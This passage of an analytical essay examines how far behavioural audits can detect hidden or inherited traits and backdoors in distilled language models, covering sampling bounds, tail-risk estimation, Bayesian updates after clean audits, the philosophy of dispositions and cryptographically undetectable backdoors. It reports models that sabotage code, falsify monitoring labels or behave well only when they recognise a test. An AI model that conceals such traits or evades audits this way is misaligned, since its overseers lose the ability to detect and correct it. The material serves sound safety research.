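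Auditors may be more likely to notice accidental traits than planted ones, because accidental traits lack the training that keeps planted ones confined to their context. Lamerton and Roger trained one model without examples of correct behaviour in similar situations. It encouraged extreme acts in 22% of conversations where the condition was absent, compared with 1.5% for the carefully trained model of the same size. It also did so in 19% of conversations about the wrong politician. However, a student can inherit a trait's confinement to its context, or the teacher's denial of the trait, along with the trait itself, as happened with the refusal backdoors and the later checkpoints of the AuditBench students.

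The scoring is generous in some games. The AuditBench agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses. Some of those guesses could be right by luck, particularly for self-promotion and emotional bonding, which an ordinary Llama model sometimes claims as its own goals. AuditBench reports no runs on models without a planted behaviour, so the published figures don't show how often the agent would have "found" one of the 14 behaviours in a model that had none. A developer needs that false-positive rate as much as the sensitivity to turn an audit's result into a probability.

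Audits of models built for release avoid the artificiality of planted traits, but they can't show what share of a model's traits they find, because nobody knows the full set. Anthropic's agents audited Claude Opus 4 before release and found several unplanned behaviours, including a tendency for some long conversations to drift into expressions of spiritual bliss. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers.

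The blind test of the AuditBench students comes closest to measuring sensitivity to inherited traits, because those students acquired their knowledge from a teacher, mostly without visible examples. But the auditor read only answers to a fixed list of questions, and the researchers used the correct answer to pick the most revealing checkpoint. In a closer test, researchers would plant a conditional trait in a teacher, distil the teacher into students using filtered data, mix those students with placebo students, and let auditors question all of them without knowing which were which. There appears to be no published test of this kind.

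## How much does a clean test result rule out?

When an audit finds no sign of the trait, the auditor can make a precise claim about how often the student shows it on inputs like those tested. Any claim about other inputs, or about the chance that the student has the trait at all, requires further assumptions and depends heavily on them.

### Three divided by the rate

Suppose the student shows the trait with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent. Then m tests all miss the trait with probability (1 − p)^m, which is close to e^(−pm) for small p. To have a 95% chance of seeing the trait at least once, the auditor must reduce this probability to 5%, which takes about ln(20)/p tests, or roughly 3/p.

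| How often the trait shows on test inputs | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,600,000 |

By the same formula, if the student showed the trait on 0.1% of inputs or more, 3,000 tests would all come out clean at most 5% of the time. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can therefore report with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The probability that the rate is that low isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the trait was before testing.

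No number of clean tests brings the limit down to zero, and even a limit of 0.1% may be high. A model that answers a million requests a day could show the trait 1,000 times a day and stay within that limit.

In the formula, p is the chance that a test prompt reveals the trait, which can be much smaller than the chance that the prompt contains the trigger. The student models that inherited the French backdoor answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name. If one test prompt in 1,000 contained such a name, an auditor would need nearly 13,000 tests, rather than 3,000, for a 95% chance of seeing a French answer. A test also reveals the trait only if the scoring method detects it. More tests would not have fixed this problem in Mansurov and colleagues' study, where the scoring method missed the student models' paraphrased refusals.

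The formula also assumes that a student without the trait would never fail the test, which is often false. The original Llama model in Askin and colleagues' experiment gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Suppose a placebo student does the same, and an inherited trait raises the rate to 8%. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, an auditor needs about 15,000 answers from each student to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the placebo student never showed the trait, 300 answers would give the same chance of detecting a trait that appears in 1% of answers.

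### Many answers to the same question

An auditor who asks eight questions 100 times each collects 800 answers but has only eight chances to include the trigger. The formula applies only to independent tests, and repeated answers to one question are independent samples of how the model responds to it, but not independent chances to include the trigger.

A model's answers vary randomly, so a test that takes only one answer per prompt can miss harmful behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. When the models gave a single answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama 3.1 8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Olmo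 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The order of the models also changed. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B looked equally safe in the single-answer test, but with 10,000 answers Llama complied with more requests.

The team then had another AI model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. Rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million tries, but 19% of the time with the most effective rewording. An auditor who sampled 10,000 answers to the original wording would very probably have seen no harmful ones.

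These models had no planted or inherited trigger, so even ordinary bad behaviour can depend sharply on the wording of the input. For a conditional trait, an auditor with a fixed budget should usually test many different inputs a few times each, unless they already suspect a particular context and want to know how often the trait appears there.

### When people use the student differently

A clean result on a large and varied set of tests can show that a hidden trait appears rarely, if at all, but only for inputs of the kind tested. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out the consequences of this limit, and one of its examples is a self-driving car whose test drives included very little snow. If the car's owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip, the test record gives almost no evidence about how the car will perform on those trips.

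Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and δ the share in actual use, which may be much larger. Let L be the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. The auditor draws m test inputs at random and estimates how much harm the student will do in use.

Now compare two students that behave identically without the trigger, only one of which has the trait. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the tests contains the trigger, and the auditor sees the same results from both. But the harm they do in use differs by δL. Whatever figure the auditor reports, its errors for the two students add up to at least δL, so the average error is at least half of that. Srivastava's proof is looser by a factor of two and gives

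worst-case expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose a trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in one input in 100 in use, and an auditor runs 10,000 tests. Then (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 is about 0.905 and δL/4 is 0.0025L, so their product, the lower bound on the average error, is about 0.0023L. If the trait does the greatest possible harm whenever the trigger appears, and the student is otherwise harmless, L is 1. The true rate of harm in use is then either zero or 1%, and no analysis of the test results can guarantee an average error below about 0.23 percentage points.

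The auditor's report would badly mislead a developer. By the rule above, 10,000 clean tests show that the rate of harm on test inputs is below 0.03%. This is true, since that rate is 0.001%, but in use the student would do harm 1% of the time, over thirty times the reported limit.

More tests lower the bound only if ε is above zero, meaning that test inputs sometimes contain the trigger. With 300,000 tests, the chance of missing the trigger falls to 5%, and the bound falls with it. If the test inputs never contain the trigger, the bound stays at δL/4 however many tests the auditor runs. This happened to anyone who tested the wolf students only with Qwen's own system prompt while customers used another. A backdoor is worse because δ can be 1 for someone who knows the trigger.

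The obvious remedy is to make the tests resemble actual use. If one test input in 100 contained the trigger, as in actual use, a 95% chance of including it would take 300 tests instead of 300,000. OpenAI tries to achieve this resemblance by replaying real conversations with a new model, and the method's record so far is fairly good. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92% of the time.

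In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the simulation's estimates of the actual rates were less reliable. They were more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. These six included all four categories where the rate in use had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but only two of the five where it had changed less.

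The researchers attribute this partly to a fixed bias in the method, which matters most when little has changed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests. That seems right for conditional traits, because the 3/p rule still applies to replayed conversations. If a trigger appears in one in ten million real conversations, testing for it would require replaying 30 million.

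### When the auditor chooses each question

Few auditors draw their questions at random. They follow up whatever looks odd, and Srivastava also proves a limit for an auditor who can choose every question in light of all the earlier answers. The proof uses a trigger scattered over the possible inputs without any pattern, so that it covers a share ε of them. Whatever the auditor asks next, the question has the same chance ε of containing the trigger, so m questions find it with probability at most mε. The worst-case expected error is then at least

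(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same figures as before, this comes to about 0.000002L, a thousand times smaller than the bound for random testing, because δ has dropped out. A trigger scattered at random is on average as rare in use as it is in testing, so an auditor who misses it makes only a small error. A trigger can be both impossible to find and common in use only if somebody who knows it supplies it, as with triggers built on cryptography.

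The theorem concerns the worst trigger anyone could construct. Srivastava says that the bounds don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers, and leaves open whether clever questioning beats random testing on more natural ones. Some evidence suggests that it can. The students with the French backdoor and the warm-up model in Jane Street's contest also responded to inputs that resembled their triggers, so an auditor who noticed one odd answer could have tested similar inputs. The proof assumes that the student behaves exactly like a harmless one whenever the trigger is absent, which rules out such clues.

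But an auditor can miss a trigger even when it isn't random. The politician in Lamerton and Roger's experiment was an ordinary topic of conversation, yet the audits missed the model's loyalty until the auditor knew the politician's name. Real triggers probably lie somewhere between those with a pattern an auditor can follow and those that are effectively random, and there is no theorem for predicting where an inherited one will fall.

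### Forecasting from near misses

The calculations so far count each test only as a pass or a fail. But a model that gave a clean answer may have had a 1% chance of giving a harmful one, or a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict behaviour that has not yet appeared in any test.

For each test question, they measure the probability that the model shows the behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they ask more questions. If Q(n) is the level that one question in n reaches, they find that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. They fit this curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it. With invented figures, a forecast might look like this:

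| Number of questions | Highest probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (10^−6) | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (10^−4) | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (10^−2.7) | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (10^−1.8) | forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of questions grows tenfold. A developer who asked 1,000 questions would probably have seen no harmful answer, but could still predict that the worst of 100,000 questions would produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

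Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of rare bad answers on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability of a bad answer to any single question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. In other experiments, they forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among as many as 500,000 questions.

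To save computing, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a word that would indicate harm. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

A further experiment comes closer to testing for conditional traits because it varied the system prompt. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, to see whether a rare one would push it towards the bad option on multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On questions where no prompt in the test set had done so, the forecast of the bad option's highest probability was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.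 The method can therefore work for a trait that depends on context, at least when many contexts each shift the model a little.

The extrapolation fails when the trait has a sharp trigger. Suppose one input in 100,000 contains the trigger and the student shows the trait almost only then. A test set of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of not including it. In that case, the ten highest probabilities come from ordinary inputs, where the student behaves like a placebo student. The auditor would make the same forecast for both, because the curve gives no sign of the jump that the trigger would cause.

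Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may be too small to capture the extreme cases. They also assume that people will use the model on the same kinds of input as the tests contain. Their method can therefore estimate much rarer behaviour from the same sample than the 3/p rule can, but it does not address the gap between ε and δ. It might help only with traits that have no sharp boundary between the inputs that elicit them and those that don't, such as the misalignment of the model trained on poisoned fish recipes, which appeared at different rates across the seaside questions.

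### Searching for rare behaviour more efficiently

Other researchers try to reach rare behaviour in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the general technique, called multilevel splitting. The technique breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones, so one in 100,000 becomes five successive steps of one in ten. At each step, it keeps the inputs that came closest to producing the behaviour, varies them and looks for closer ones.

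*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models accessible only through prompts and answers. Its method estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 tests per model, and it worked on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the prompts are strings of tokens produced by a mathematical formula, and the team warns against reading the results as rates in actual use.

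The technique also needs a score that rises as the search gets closer to its target. Length works as a score because an answer of 2,000 words is closer to 10,000 than an answer of 50 is. A trigger phrase often provides no such score, because a prompt containing half of it may get the same answer as any other prompt. Some students do respond to prompts that nearly match the trigger, as the Qwen students of Sumit and colleagues did. The search would have a score to follow with these students, but an auditor can't know in advance whether a student is one of them.

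*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can simply compute a suitable score. The ideal score would be the probability that the behaviour will occur, given the text so far. Before the first word, that probability is the unknown figure the auditor is trying to find.

Their own method, a form of importance sampling, changes the model's weights to make the behaviour common, then corrects for the change. If the original model would write an answer once in a million tries and the altered model writes it once in a hundred, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. In the setting that was easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. Angell and colleagues use a milder version, which adds a steering vector to the model's activations,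 and need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than usual.

Both methods require the student's weights, so they go beyond a behavioural audit. Both also estimate how often a behaviour occurs in response to one fixed input. If that input lacks the trigger, the correct estimate may be the same for a student with a backdoor as for a placebo student, in which case a more efficient method would not help tell them apart.

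Before Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared such methods under equal conditions in *PosteriorBench*, it was hard to judge how well the methods work when the only signal is a yes or a no. They drew a billion answers from a small Qwen model, 50 million to each of 20 ordinary prompts. They then chose 21 combinations of a prompt and a behaviour, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, where the behaviour appeared in anywhere from about one in ten to one in 100,000 answers. With so many real examples, they could check whether a method produced the behaviour in the same forms as the model naturally does.

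No method gave accurate results with little compute. Writing system prompts that ask for the behaviour, or steering the model towards it, took little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. The swearing these methods produced, for instance, often looked nothing like the swearing the model produced without them. Fine-tuning on genuine examples matched them after about a million runs and then did better. Several more elaborate training methods from earlier papers mostly did worse than this simple fine-tuning, largely because they found too few examples of the rarest behaviours to learn from.

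The benchmark also tested how well the methods could estimate how common a behaviour is. The best of the methods that used little compute were typically wrong by a factor of between 20 and 90. Fine-tuning, at its maximum of nearly four million runs, was typically wrong by a factor of four. Methods that had moved far from the model's natural answers mostly underestimated how common the behaviour was, which is the more dangerous error for an auditor. Plain sampling has a 95% chance of showing a one-in-100,000 behaviour within 300,000 answers, so it is the better choice for an auditor who only wants to know whether the behaviour occurs that often.

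The methods that use little compute also performed poorly on models of about 30 billion parameters. All the methods did worse on two behaviours that only an AI judge could recognise, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body, even though these occurred more than once in 10,000 answers. Xun and colleagues note that the search can be extended to prompts by having an AI model play the user and looking for rare whole conversations. This wider search would be relevant to unknown triggers, but it should be harder than searching with fixed prompts, where the methods already perform poorly.

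### From a clean audit to a probability

A developer deciding whether to release a student usually wants to know how likely it is to have the trait, given that the audit found nothing. Bayes' rule gives the answer from three inputs. The prior π is the probability of the trait before the audit, s is the audit's sensitivity, and f is its false-alarm rate, the chance that it reports the trait in a student without it. After a clean audit,

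probability of the trait = π(1 − s) ÷ [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that the prior is 20% and the audit never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such students, 200 have the trait and 800 don't. An audit with 60% sensitivity catches 120 of the 200, and the other 80 get a clean result along with the 800. The probability that a student with a clean result has the trait is therefore 80 in 880, or about 9%. With 10% sensitivity, the audit misses 180, and the probability is 180 in 980, or about 18%.

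| Assumed sensitivity | Probability of the trait after a clean audit (20% before) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 96% | 1% |

A sensitivity of 10% isn't too pessimistic. In the example where one test input in 100,000 contains the trigger, an auditor who runs 10,000 tests has a 9.5% chance of including it. A clean result would then reduce a 20% suspicion to only about 18%. Measured sensitivities in auditing games range from zero to nearly 100%, so how much a clean result rules out depends largely on which figure is used.

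Repeating a clean audit lowers the probability that the model has the trait only if the second run could catch what the first one missed. If two audits each find the trait 60% of the time and are independent, both miss it 16% of the time, and two clean results lower the probability from 9% to about 4%. If the 60% instead means that the audit always finds some kinds of trait and never finds the rest, a second run misses the same traits again, and the probability stays at 9%. The AuditBench results suggest something in between, since the same agent found some behaviours in nearly every run and others in hardly any. A second audit is more useful if it uses different questions, prompts and tools.

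False alarms also weaken a clean result. Suppose the audit with 60% sensitivity also reports a hidden trait in half of the students that don't have one. Only 400 of the 800 students without the trait then get a clean result, and the 80 missed cases make up about 17% of all clean results. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a student has the trait only from 20% to about 17%. Prasanna and colleagues' auditor had a false-alarm rate close to 50%.

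The prior is the hardest input to defend. A developer can estimate it for a named trait by multiplying the chance that the teacher has the trait by the chance that this form of distillation passes it on. If those were 40% and 50%, the prior would be 20%. Transfer experiments help somewhat in estimating the second figure, but they cover few traits and give very different rates for distillation on sampled text and distillation on output probabilities. If the prior is 1%, a clean result from an audit with 10% sensitivity lowers the probability that the student has the trait only to 0.9%. The developer may be right to release that student, but nearly all of the reassurance comes from the low prior.

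A single sensitivity figure also doesn't show how a clean audit changes which traits the developer should worry about. Suppose the 20% consists of a 10% chance of a trait tied to a common topic, which the audit finds nine times out of ten, and a 10% chance of a trait with a narrow trigger, which it never finds. After a clean audit, the total falls to about 12%. The chance of the trait tied to a common topic falls to about 1%, while the chance of the trait with a narrow trigger rises slightly, to about 11%.

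## Could a trait be hidden from every behavioural test?

A model with fixed weights and a limit on input length has a finite number of possible inputs. An auditor who could try every input enough times would miss only traits that no input brings out. Nobody can do this, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different prompts of only ten tokens. In practice, a trait can therefore also escape testing if finding an input that reveals it would take more computing than anyone could ever do.

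Philosophers have long debated whether the first is possible, and cryptographers have proved that the second is possible. A distilled student probably can't inherit a backdoor as strong as those in the proofs, but it can inherit one with a trigger nobody could guess.

### Finks, masks and Lewis's analysis

The simple conditional analysis is the simplest account of dispositions. It holds that a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response when the stimulus occurred. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among those who held this view. If they were right, a tester could check for a disposition just by applying the stimulus and observing the response.

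In 1994, the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the simple analysis of dispositions, which says that an object has a disposition if and only if it would respond in the relevant way when tested. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that senses an approaching conductor and makes a dead wire live before the two touch. The wire would conduct when touched, so the simple analysis wrongly counts it as live beforehand. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it, so that the test removes the disposition the tester is looking for. The device doesn't have to act instantly, because dispositions usually take time to have their effect and a fink only has to interrupt the process. Bird (2004) gives the example of a poison, which must first interact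 with the body's metabolism.

Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird added cases where the disposition remains but something blocks its effect. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. Johnston calls the packing a mask, and Bird calls such a thing an antidote. There are also mimics, which produce the response without the disposition. In one example, a man who hates styrofoam tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it isn't fragile.

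Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, kept the conditional but added a requirement about what the object is like inside. Slightly simplified, his reformed analysis is:

x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has, at t, some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause r.

The full version also requires B to include everything within the object that helps cause the response. For a live wire, B might be its free electrons. The reverse electro-fink would remove B, but the wire would conduct if it kept B, so the analysis correctly counts it as live.

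Lewis defends the requirement with a story about a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass. The sorcerer decides to make it unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it, but does nothing until then. The glass is an exact copy of others from the same production line. Since those are fragile, Lewis concludes that this one is too, even though the sorcerer would keep it from breaking.

Masks remain a problem for this analysis, because the packed glass keeps its B and still doesn't break. Schlosser argues in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that a modified version can handle both finks and masks. Lewis suspected that masking was largely a matter of how we describe the disposition. We can say that an antidote masks a poison's disposition to kill, or that the poison is disposed to kill when someone takes it without the antidote.

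### Which of these does a language model resemble?

An ordinary test doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can't lose a trait the way Martin's wire goes dead. A fink would have to alter or replace the model during the test. This could happen if the system keeps learning while it runs, or if a company, like the sorcerer, intervenes by sending an auditor's questions to a safer version of its model. In the second case, the auditor would learn little about the version that customers use.

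Masks, which hide a disposition without removing it, are more familiar. Many developers run a filter that blocks harmful answers before the user sees them. The model behind the filter may still be disposed to write such answers, and anyone who runs the weights without the filter removes the mask. Auditors also meet mimics, which show the behaviour without having the trait. One ordinary Llama model, for example, made up a secret goal when its prompt forbade it to deny having one.

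A student that behaves well because it recognises a test is harder to classify, because whatever blocks the trait is in the same weights as the trait. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird consider people who follow a rule but sometimes make mistakes. They argue that we can't credit such a person with a straightforward disposition to follow the rule, masked by other dispositions, if some of those other dispositions are intrinsic to the person and fairly permanent. By the same reasoning, the student has a narrow disposition to sabotage code when nothing looks like a test, rather than a general disposition to sabotage code that is masked when it recognises one.

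Other philosophers disagree. Lewis thought that a glass could be disposed to break when struck and also disposed not to, if another of its intrinsic properties would make it lose its fragility when struck. An auditor doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because both descriptions predict the same outputs. But the narrower description is more useful, since it specifies the conditions a test needs to bring out the trait.

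Most conditional traits involve neither a fink nor a mask. A student with a backdoor hasn't shown the trait because the stimulus hasn't occurred, just as a sugar cube doesn't dissolve if nobody puts it in water.

### A trait that no input would bring out

Suppose a student gave the same probabilities as a placebo student for every possible input. On the simple conditional analysis, it would have no trait that the placebo student lacks. The result is the same on Lewis's analysis, even if the student's weights contain the basis of a trait that something else in them always blocks. The basis would stay in place, but the response still wouldn't follow. Philosophers who think that a thing can mask its own dispositions could still say that the student has the blocked trait.

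The tenth generation of owl students shows roughly what this could look like. They never mentioned owls with an empty system prompt, but the change in their internal activity was enough to make the original model mention them. These students still mentioned owls under their usual prompt, so their preference was not hidden from every input. If a trait were fully blocked, only a change to the model itself could release it, such as further training that happened to weaken the block.

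Whether such a trait matters depends on who can change the model. If a developer keeps the weights private and never trains the student again, the trait will do no harm. It also counts as absent if the standard is that the student behaves like a placebo student in every circumstance. If the developer publishes the weights, other people will train the student further, and a certificate would have to cover the modified versions too. Testing the unmodified student can't show how those versions behave, even if the tests include every possible input.

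For traits that show only some of the time, a proposal by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman fits better than a single conditional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. One thing can then be more disposed to respond than another, and an auditor measures this difference by comparing a student with a placebo student.

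The main objection is that there seems to be no principled way to count or weight the possible cases. Auditors have the same problem when they choose a population of test inputs. The wolf student's rate changed with the system prompt, so no single figure gives the strength of its preference.

### What finite testing leaves open

Auditors test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises what they therefore cannot conclude. Let H be the finite set of exchanges that an audit can produce, and let θ be a complete description of how a model behaves in every possible exchange. Let z be anything the model can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as a standard system prompt.

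The theorem assumes that the auditor sees the model's behaviour only in H, that some possible models behave in ways that depend on z, and that at least two possible models, θ and θ′, behave identically in H but differently elsewhere. No test confined to H can then distinguish θ from θ′.

The probability of any exchange is the product of the probabilities of the auditor's messages and of the model's replies. The message probabilities are the same for both models, and by the third assumption so are the reply probabilities. Any set of results is therefore as likely from θ as from θ′. If θ′ has the trait and θ doesn't, the audit's sensitivity for this pair equals its false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, a clean result leaves the probability of the trait unchanged.

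The proof rests almost entirely on the third assumption, which is nearly the conclusion itself. The second isn't needed in the proof, although it makes the third more plausible. Logically, then, the theorem adds little to what philosophers of science call the underdetermination of theory by data, the principle that any finite set of observations fits more than one theory. Engineers who test a bridge with a thousand lorries haven't ruled out that it will collapse under the next one, but they have good reason to trust it because they know how it was built and how bridges fail. Similarly, the theorem shows that behavioural tests can't provide certainty, but it doesn't show how probable θ′ is. The tests could still support a certificate with a small chance of error if there were independent evidence that models like θ′ are rare.

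Santos-Grueiro acknowledges the connection with underdetermination and presents the result as conditional. The claimed difference is that an auditor's choice of test can affect how the model behaves during it, which matters in practice. A geologist who doubts a theory can examine rocks at another site without her visit changing them. But if a model responds to a telltale feature of tests, new tests with the same feature add little evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, however varied they are in other ways.

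A simulation of agents crossing a grid with deadly lava illustrates how tests can miss a trait. In the tests, guardrails always marked the bridge. One agent avoided the lava everywhere, while another took risky shortcuts when there were few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails appeared in only half of the layouts, the failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

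The more useful result for an auditor is a bound on how far behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in use:

V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between tests and real use, and I is the amount of information (in natural units) that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test. The bound holds because the model can react to being tested only through what it observes. For example, if an ideal guesser with the same observations, shown tests and real exchanges equally often, could identify 55% of them correctly, then I is about 0.005 and V is at most 10 percentage points. An auditor who makes tests look more like real use therefore gets a guarantee, but only about average behaviour. If one real exchange in a million contains a backdoor's trigger, I barely changes, even though the trigger works every time.

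Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to give one fixed label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced real use. With the prompts from training, the model chose the right label every time, even for new questions. With reworded prompts, it chose the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and gave neither label in two thirds of them. It had mostly learned the wording of the two training prompts. The experiment shows that a model can pass one fixed test perfectly while having a second mode of behaviour. But an auditor who rephrased the system prompt would have noticed something odd, so a trait would have to be much better hidden than this to escape every feasible test.

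### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model's behaviour can be hidden from behavioural tests. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The bank can check the model's accuracy on as many past applications as it likes and find nothing wrong.

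Their first theorem applies to any method of training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they exist, somebody can add a backdoor such that no efficient procedure without the key can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. Someone with unlimited time could still find a trigger by trying every input.

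With this backdoor, unlike with an ordinary trigger phrase, reading the model's full description also doesn't help anyone find an input that sets it off, although it may reveal that something has been added. Nor does seeing other people's triggered inputs help anyone make a new one.

The second theorem is stronger but narrower. For certain simple networks with a single hidden layer, no efficient procedure can tell whether there is a backdoor, even given the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept because developers normally go on to train all of a network's layers, which the proof doesn't cover.

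Srivastava applies this kind of hiding to estimates of harm. Under the sampling bounds, an auditor who missed a randomly scattered trigger would make only a small error. The trapdoor theorem describes a case where that guarantee fails. It assumes a trapdoor one-way function, which is infeasible to reverse without a secret. It also assumes that the model checks for the trigger internally, that whoever supplies the inputs in deployment holds the secret, and that the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Then every input in deployment can contain the trigger, while a random test input contains it with probability 2^−n, where n is the length in bits of the part that has to match. For n = 128, that is about 3 in 10^39. No efficient auditor can tell the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than chance.

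It is debatable how much Srivastava's result adds to Goldwasser and colleagues' first theorem. The key in that theorem already works on any input, so its holder could also put the trigger in every input. Their guarantee is also stronger, because it holds even when the auditor reads the model's description. Srivastava's fails if the auditor can compute the one-way function in the forward direction, because it is then easy to make a triggered input, as Srivastava acknowledges. Srivastava's contribution is mainly to turn a result about detection into one about risk, by showing that a model can pass every feasible behavioural test and still do harm every time somebody uses it.

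### Triggers learned from examples

Both results assume that somebody designs the backdoor and builds it into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a model can't learn such a backdoor from poisoned training data if the secret rule affects training only through the examples' labels, that is, by determining which examples show the bad behaviour.

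The argument is that planting a rule by training is a way of learning it. Suppose an attacker trains a model on examples labelled by the secret rule, and the model then reacts wrongly to at most 5% of new triggered inputs and at most 5% of other new inputs. Anyone with the same number of labelled examples, including a defender, can repeat the training and identify triggers with the same error rates by checking which inputs the resulting model reacts to. So an attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

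Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of sixteen numbers. The trigger depended on a single number in a secret position under one rule, and on a secret combination of all sixteen under the other. The attacker used 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender trained on the same number. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Secret rule | Backdoored models, training examples | Backdoored models, new inputs | Defender's reconstruction, new inputs |
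|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All sixteen positions | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models memorised many examples of the harder rule but learned nothing that worked on new inputs. The defender also did about as well as the attacker on three published backdoor attacks, which were based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics.

The defender in this argument has the weights, every system prompt, the training method and, most importantly, a representative set of inputs labelled as triggered or not, which is far more than a behavioural auditor has. Kaneko treats getting those examples as a separate problem and notes that this is hard when the trigger is rare. In one experiment, the defender got them by using a tool that searches the weights for likely triggers. This worked about as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one or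 two strings. When the trigger required all ten strings to be present, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

The reply is therefore of little help to an auditor who has only the student's outputs. A model can easily learn a password of ten random tokens from examples, so the password isn't cryptographic in Kaneko's sense, but an auditor without any examples would have to guess one prompt in 10^50. The auditor may still find clues, because a model that learned its trigger from examples may also react to other prompts. In the number experiment, models with the one-position rule also reacted to 4% to 9% of untriggered sequences.

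### Could a student inherit an undetectable backdoor?

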